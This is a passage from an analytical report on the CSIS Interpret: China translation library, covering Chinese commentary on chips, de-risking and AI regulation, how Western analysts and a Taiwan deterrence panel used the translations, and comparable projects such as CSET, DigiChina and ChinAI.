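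Lu Feng of Peking University writes most directly about chips. In its headnote, CSIS says that Lu wants China to build a complete domestic supply chain, in which Chinese chip companies buy from and sell to one another. He thinks American controls will make this easier, presumably because companies that lose foreign suppliers have more reason to try domestic ones. He also wants Beijing to use access to China's huge market as leverage over how far the controls extend. Lu therefore sees some opportunity in the chip restrictions, which Huang and Yao see mainly as a barrier to catching up.

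The articles on de-risking also disagree. Jian Junbo, who studies Europe at Fudan University, sees no real change of policy and thinks the term "de-risking" could be worse for China than "decoupling". He argues that talk of risk makes controls sound reasonable, appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous China is, and helps Europe and the United States coordinate. Two Chinese economists are less worried, because they expect disputes with allies, business interests and party politics to restrain Washington. They advise Beijing to improve relations with American allies, trade more with developing countries, keep talking to Washington and invest in its own science.

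A later commentary by Jeannette Chu, Karen Sutter and Michael Enright may also deal with trade restrictions, but its entry in CSIS's list of commentaries gives neither a subject nor a date. Chu was the export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010 and now advises businesses on export controls and sanctions, according to CSIS's *Jeannette Chu*. The commentary is probably from after April 2024, when the older list on the main CSIS website ends.

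### Recent additions and missing documents

None of the 21 documents is clearly from 2025 or 2026, although CSIS has kept publishing on other subjects. The Third Plenum document, the first of ten in CSIS's AI list, explains decisions from July 2024. CSIS could have filed newer AI documents under another subject.

Several basic documents do not appear among the 21 either:

- the interim measures on generative AI from 2023
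- any draft of a general AI law
- the AI Safety Governance Framework
- technical standards for AI

They could be on other pages of the lists, so this does not prove that the library lacks them.

The 2023 measures would be the most serious omission. The CAC and six other departments wrote them, and they took effect on August 15, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates AI-Generated Content* (2023). They carry over the test from the algorithm provisions. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, explains that companies whose generative AI services could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. Someone who read only the library's 2022 articles would understand the filing system but could easily miss that it now covers chatbots.

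Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and on keeping AI-generated content within state rules. It says they pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or to AI that escapes human control. The main event at the conference was the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization resembles the body that Huang and Yao proposed in 2023, but there is no evidence that their article influenced it.

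Policy on jobs and trade has also changed. In January 2026 the labor ministry announced plans for a policy on AI and employment, Lawfare reported. On April 7 the State Council issued 18 articles of regulations on industrial and supply chain security, which cite the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law as part of their legal basis, according to SinoInsider's *Beijing issues industrial and supply chain security regulations* (2026). The library's 2023 articles on sanctions and de-risking therefore record an earlier debate.

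## How Western analysts use the translations, and what other translators supply

The best-documented use of Interpret: China to study AI is on its own website. In an expert commentary of April 2, 2024, Arcesati and Creemers each wrote a short essay on the same four documents: Huang and Yao's article on ChatGPT, the CAICT white paper, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui's speech and the State Council report. Both analysts see a government that wants AI for economic growth but worries about its effect on political control. They differ in how much they conclude from the four texts.

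### From four documents to Chinese policy

Arcesati concludes from the speech and the State Council report that the government regards AI as a key way to strengthen the economy, above all by upgrading manufacturing. Both official texts support this modest claim. She then draws on the white paper to describe AI's dangers, chiefly to online information and network security. The library's excerpt from that paper is mostly about applications, so her essay is useful confirmation that CAICT also discussed risks.

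Arcesati's boldest forecast is that China will put considerable effort into shaping large AI models, and the standards for them, in developing countries. She finds only what she calls a hint of this in Huang and Yao's article, which proposes a regional AI organization. She relies more on her wider knowledge from outside the four documents, including that Chinese companies already provide digital networks across the Global South and that Beijing was pressing for a larger UN role in governing AI. The forecast has held up well so far, since China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026 without any major Western democracy.

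The same is true when she writes that pessimism like Huang and Yao's became more common after Washington restricted chip sales, a trend that one article can't show. Although she is a specialist, she also quotes the translator's phrase "haves and have-nots" as if it were Huang and Yao's.

Creemers goes further and sees in the documents a pattern common among experts close to the Chinese state, who describe a new technology, weigh its benefits and risks, and then recommend policy. He thinks such texts help readers anticipate policy. That pattern fits the ChatGPT article well, and probably the white paper, but the other two documents report on a speech and a cabinet meeting. He also reads the State Council report as being about AI in rural revitalization, but rural development and AI seem to have been separate items at that meeting, and the AI item was about manufacturing. The mistake is easy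 to make because the report's title mentions only the rural item.

Creemers draws three conclusions about Chinese policy. The first is that AI is critical to upgrading China's economy, which the official texts support. The second is that managing risk, especially risk to the regime, takes priority. He is probably right about that too, given how quickly the CAC regulated algorithms and chatbots, but the four documents do not establish that priority, because the two official ones are mainly about growth and most of the fears come from two academics and a research institute. The third is that industrial policy will bring China into more direct competition with the West. This follows from the stress on homegrown technology, though only Huang and Yao discuss the rivalry at any length.

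### A panel on Taiwan reads its homework

The project's translations on defense have had a more prominent audience. On March 6, 2023, CSIS held a webinar on how Chinese experts assess American efforts to deter an attack on Taiwan, and asked the panelists to read 87 pages of translations first. Moriyasu reported that Blanchette, who moderated, had chosen three papers, but CSIS's later page of written comments lists four.

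Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon official, told the panel that he was struck by how sophisticated the papers were. One author had correctly understood that much of the American military buildup was defensive and aimed to preserve the status quo. Colby said this gave him "a little bit more confidence" that Washington could convey this if its actions matched its words. Sean Monaghan, then a visiting fellow at CSIS, called the papers "mind blowing". He had expected to find Sun Tzu in them and instead found Thomas Schelling and Glenn Snyder, two American theorists of deterrence. He was also reassured that both sides meant the same things by words like "coercion".

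The written comments in *Deterring a Cross-Strait Conflict* are less comforting. Fravel, Colby and Sisson draw very different lessons from the same material. Colby still finds hope in it, but he thinks Xi and the rest of the leadership do believe Washington wants to block unification and hold back China's growth. He admits that his preferred approach may well fail.

Taylor Fravel of MIT, who is on the project's advisory board, thinks the articles point toward a spiral in which each side answers the other's weapons with more of its own. The Chinese authors treat China as merely reacting to the United States and overlook assurances, or promises about what a country will not do if its opponent holds back. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution notes that the analysts consistently interpret American military activity and official visits to Taiwan as signs that Washington no longer firmly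 opposes Taiwanese independence. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Colby's hope that defensive moves will look defensive.

Fravel also gives a reason to discount Monaghan's reassurance. The authors generally take their information on China's armed forces from the Pentagon's annual report and the foreign press, some because they have no access to Chinese assessments and others perhaps for political cover. Scholars who rely on American books and reports will sound familiar to American or European readers, but they may not trust American intentions, and Chinese generals may not think as they do.

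At the webinar, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund joked that nobody knows what Xi reads, but she could guarantee that he does not read these articles. She still wanted American officials to read them, because other people in the Chinese system may read them, and because an official who spots a misunderstanding of American policy can correct it with Beijing.

Her example was a call on October 30, 2020, in which General Mark Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not preparing a strike in the South China Sea. The call shows why misreadings are dangerous, but it is weaker evidence for the value of translations because, in Moriyasu's account, the warning came from a review of intelligence.

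Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that better understanding would change much. He said China's buildup makes anything short of rapid American reinforcement look weak, so moving away from that approach would be politically very difficult.

### What scholars' articles reveal about the leadership

The Center for Strategic Translation also took up Glaser's objection at an event in Washington on January 18, probably in 2023. Tanner Greer asked three people who work with Chinese texts what "establishment intellectuals", scholars who work within the Chinese system, can tell outsiders about China's politics. As an American comparison, he said that if Blanchette writes something about China, that doesn't mean the president is carrying out Blanchette's ideas.

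Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research starts with the Party's official statements, which are often vague, and turns to scholars at state research centers, who know what the vocabulary refers to. She compares the statements to scripture and the scholars to the priests who explain it. She does not try to find out whether Xi listens to a given author. Even an obscure lecturer in Chengdu can help her understand what a debate is about, but she reads 50, 60 or 100 papers on a question and looks for recurring themes and terms.

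David Ownby, a historian at the University of Montreal who founded the translation website Reading the China Dream, is more doubtful about the link to policy. Most of the writers he reads rarely mention Xi. He described an article by Yao Yang, who headed a Peking University school that some call the government's "number one think tank". On July 2, 2021, the day after the Party celebrated its centenary, Yao published a long argument that China should adapt Marxism through Confucianism. The Party had spent weeks promoting its own account of how to make Marxism Chinese, which left out Confucianism, and Ownby read the article as a form of resistance.

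Yao's position would count strongly in favor of his article under CSIS's first selection criterion, but he was departing from the official line, which complicates judging a text by its author's job. His article also shows that a well-placed scholar can disagree in public, which is a good reason to translate such articles.

Blanchette, then co-director of Interpret: China, acknowledged the project's limits. He compared a foreigner reading a single article to a Martian who watches one minute of Tucker Carlson's show without knowing who Carlson is. He also said that choosing what to translate is subjective and has political effects in the United States, and that people on all sides dig up individual documents to support a story they already believe. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* later made a similar point about the library itself.

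The panelists did not think party directives were written in a secret code. Greer pointed out that a party with 90 million members has to write directives that a Mr. Wang in rural Gansu can follow. Blanchette thought outsiders with technical knowledge often notice what China specialists miss, and said the field probably needed more technology experts who then learn about China. Greer added that Chinese writers can comment far more freely on America than on China, so an article about American society may really be about their own. Some Chinese criticism of American AI companies could likewise be about China.

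Rolland's method sets a high standard for the ChatGPT article. To find out whether Huang and Yao's idea of a regional AI organization reflected wider opinion, an analyst would have to look for it in dozens of other papers, because four texts of different kinds are not enough.

CSIS's *Translation Matters*, an essay on the project's website, examines a 2020 State Department report that used a 2013 speech by Xi as evidence that China seeks a "dominant position" in the world. *Translation Matters* argues that the department got the grammar wrong, and that Xi was talking about showing the superiority of socialism within China. It also doubts that the speech was announcing a strategy, although the Party later reprinted it. If that is right, an official American account of Chinese ambitions relied heavily on a few mistranslated words.

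### Citations in outside work

It is hard to find any work on AI from outside CSIS that cites the library, but some may well exist, since search engines are bad at finding footnotes. Other readers may use the translations without citing them. USCC's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs* (2022) is a chapter on security and foreign policy from the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Several of its footnotes give a Chinese source followed by the word "Translation" but no translator's name, so a reader cannot tell whether the commission's staff used the library.

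When papers on AI cite translations, they often cite translations of official documents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the idea of an AI arms race, cites an English version of the report on Xi's April 2025 Politburo study session on AI. The library has few official documents on AI, which may partly explain why citations to it are hard to find in this literature.

### Reading the originals instead

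Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took a different approach from the CSIS commentators in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and had researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. The researchers labeled passages line by line according to the risk or governance method they discussed, which produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the authors then independently judged whether the countries' views on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

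They found strong overlap on four topics: giving users information about AI systems, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety and consulting many groups. Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability and several other subjects. Other topics fell in between, with both countries using similar words for different concerns. CAICT, for example, tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but filed this under content security, along with gambling and pornography. American officials were asking whether AI would make it easier to build a weapon than the internet already does.

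The choice of documents matters most on the subject of persuasion. Siddiqui and colleagues found limited recognition in China that AI's ability to persuade people could be dangerous, although they noted that Chinese rules have long covered algorithms that can sway public opinion. Huang and Yao, however, treat persuasion as the main danger of generative AI. Someone who read the library's longest AI article accurately could therefore think China was more worried than the United States about AI persuasion, while someone who read the 44 documents just as accurately could easily conclude the opposite.

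Reading more documents does not remove the problem of selection. Siddiqui and colleagues took their government texts from a policy database and a report by Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. They left out think-tank reports, court decisions and international declarations, but included 13 documents from Chinese companies. They did not formally measure how consistently the researchers labeled passages. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor has since rescinded. Still, anyone who disagrees with their conclusions can see how they reached them and repeat the analysis, which is much harder with an expert's essay on four texts.

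Even these researchers credited China Law Translate for translating the algorithm provisions, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for a safety standard, and Jeffrey Ding, one of the coauthors, for CAICT's test results.

### Other translation projects

CSET fills much of the gap in translations of official AI documents. It has translated *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft law by a group of legal scholars that included Zhang and Yang. The draft would cover who is liable when someone misuses an AI tool, allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and protect content that people create with AI's help. Siddiqui and colleagues noted that it would also require developers and providers of "critical" AI to assess the AI's risks at least once a year.

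The English title ends with "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", which sounds like a government bill sent out for comment. The Chinese phrase means a draft that scholars are proposing. CSET names the professors on the first page, so a careful reader will work this out, but someone who copies only the title could present a private proposal as a government plan.

CSET has also translated the Chinese government's draft measures on ethics reviews for AI. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*, they would apply to AI research and development in China that could endanger health, human dignity, the environment or public order. Because they come from the government, the measures are better evidence of official intentions than the scholars' law, although the draft is not binding.

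CSET's translation speed varies. It translated a February 2024 standard on the safety of generative AI within about two months. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), its translation of the national standard with the same name, is dated May 28, 2026, 13 months after the Chinese government issued the original and nearly seven months after it took effect. Readers do get the names of the translation company and the editor, the date of the translation and an archived copy of the Chinese.

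Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, lets readers vote on what he translates. They voted overwhelmingly for a 2025 CAICT report on AI safety, which he translated in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. It is worth reading for anyone who knows CAICT only from the library's 2022 excerpt. DigiChina, at Stanford, combines translation with expert analysis of technology policy. Graham Webster, its editor-in-chief at the time, discussed China's global AI plan in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (2025).

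The Center for Strategic Translation appears to have become the China Open Source Observatory at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank based in New York. The observatory describes its mission in almost the same words as the center did, and Greer is now its deputy director, under Rush Doshi. However, CFR announced the observatory as a new venture to acquire, digitize and translate "vast quantities" of Chinese material, so it probably combines the old center with a much larger project.

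CFR (2026) expected to release the first thousand volumes, free and searchable, in spring 2026, which is far more text than the few hundred documents in the CSIS library. Language models translated the volumes, with help from engineers at Anthropic and Google, and CFR describes the accuracy as near perfect, including on military subjects. Blanchette worried about how much influence translators have when they can afford to translate only a little. Cheap, accurate machine translation removes much of that influence, but readers then have to choose what to read themselves, and many will not know a ministry's journal from a provincial one.

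| Project | Host | Material | Annotation | Access | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret: China | CSIS | Speeches, policy documents, scholars' articles | Headnotes; some expert commentary | Free, beside the Chinese | Active |
| DigiChina | Stanford | Technology laws and policies | Expert analysis | Free | Unclear; active in 2025 |
| CSET | Georgetown | AI laws, drafts, standards | Short summaries | Free, with archived originals | Active |
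| China Law Translate | Independent | Laws and regulations | Some explanation | Free | Unclear |
| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding | Chinese articles and reports on AI | Ding's introductions | Free; voluntary payments | Probably active |
| Concordia AI's newsletter | Concordia AI | Chinese AI safety news and research | Mostly analysis | Free | Unclear |
| China Open Source Observatory | CFR | Books and documents in bulk | Introductions, glossaries, commentaries | Free | Active |

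### The algorithm provisions on two websites

The collections complement each other on the algorithm provisions. DigiChina translated the rules, and Interpret: China translated four Chinese articles about them. China Law Translate had also published an English version of the rules in January 2022, before they took effect, so another from CSIS would have added little.

An analyst studying whether people in China can turn off personalized feeds can use both DigiChina's translation, which gives the exact legal duty in Article 17, and the library's translation of the IT professional's complaint about trying to find the setting. An analyst who read only the rules might overstate how much choice users had in early 2022. The complaint covers only a few apps and doesn't state exactly what companies owed their users.

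The commentary also records some of the rules' drafting history, such as the draft's ban on discriminatory tags, which the final rules do not mention. Without the Renmin University scholar's article, an analyst would have to find the draft and compare the two versions clause by clause.

The rules are just as useful for checking the commentary. The CAC article cites Article 19 twice, and the rules show that the citation for the grading system is wrong. Article 19 is about older people, and the grading system is in Article 23. Article numbers are the easiest way to move between the two sites.
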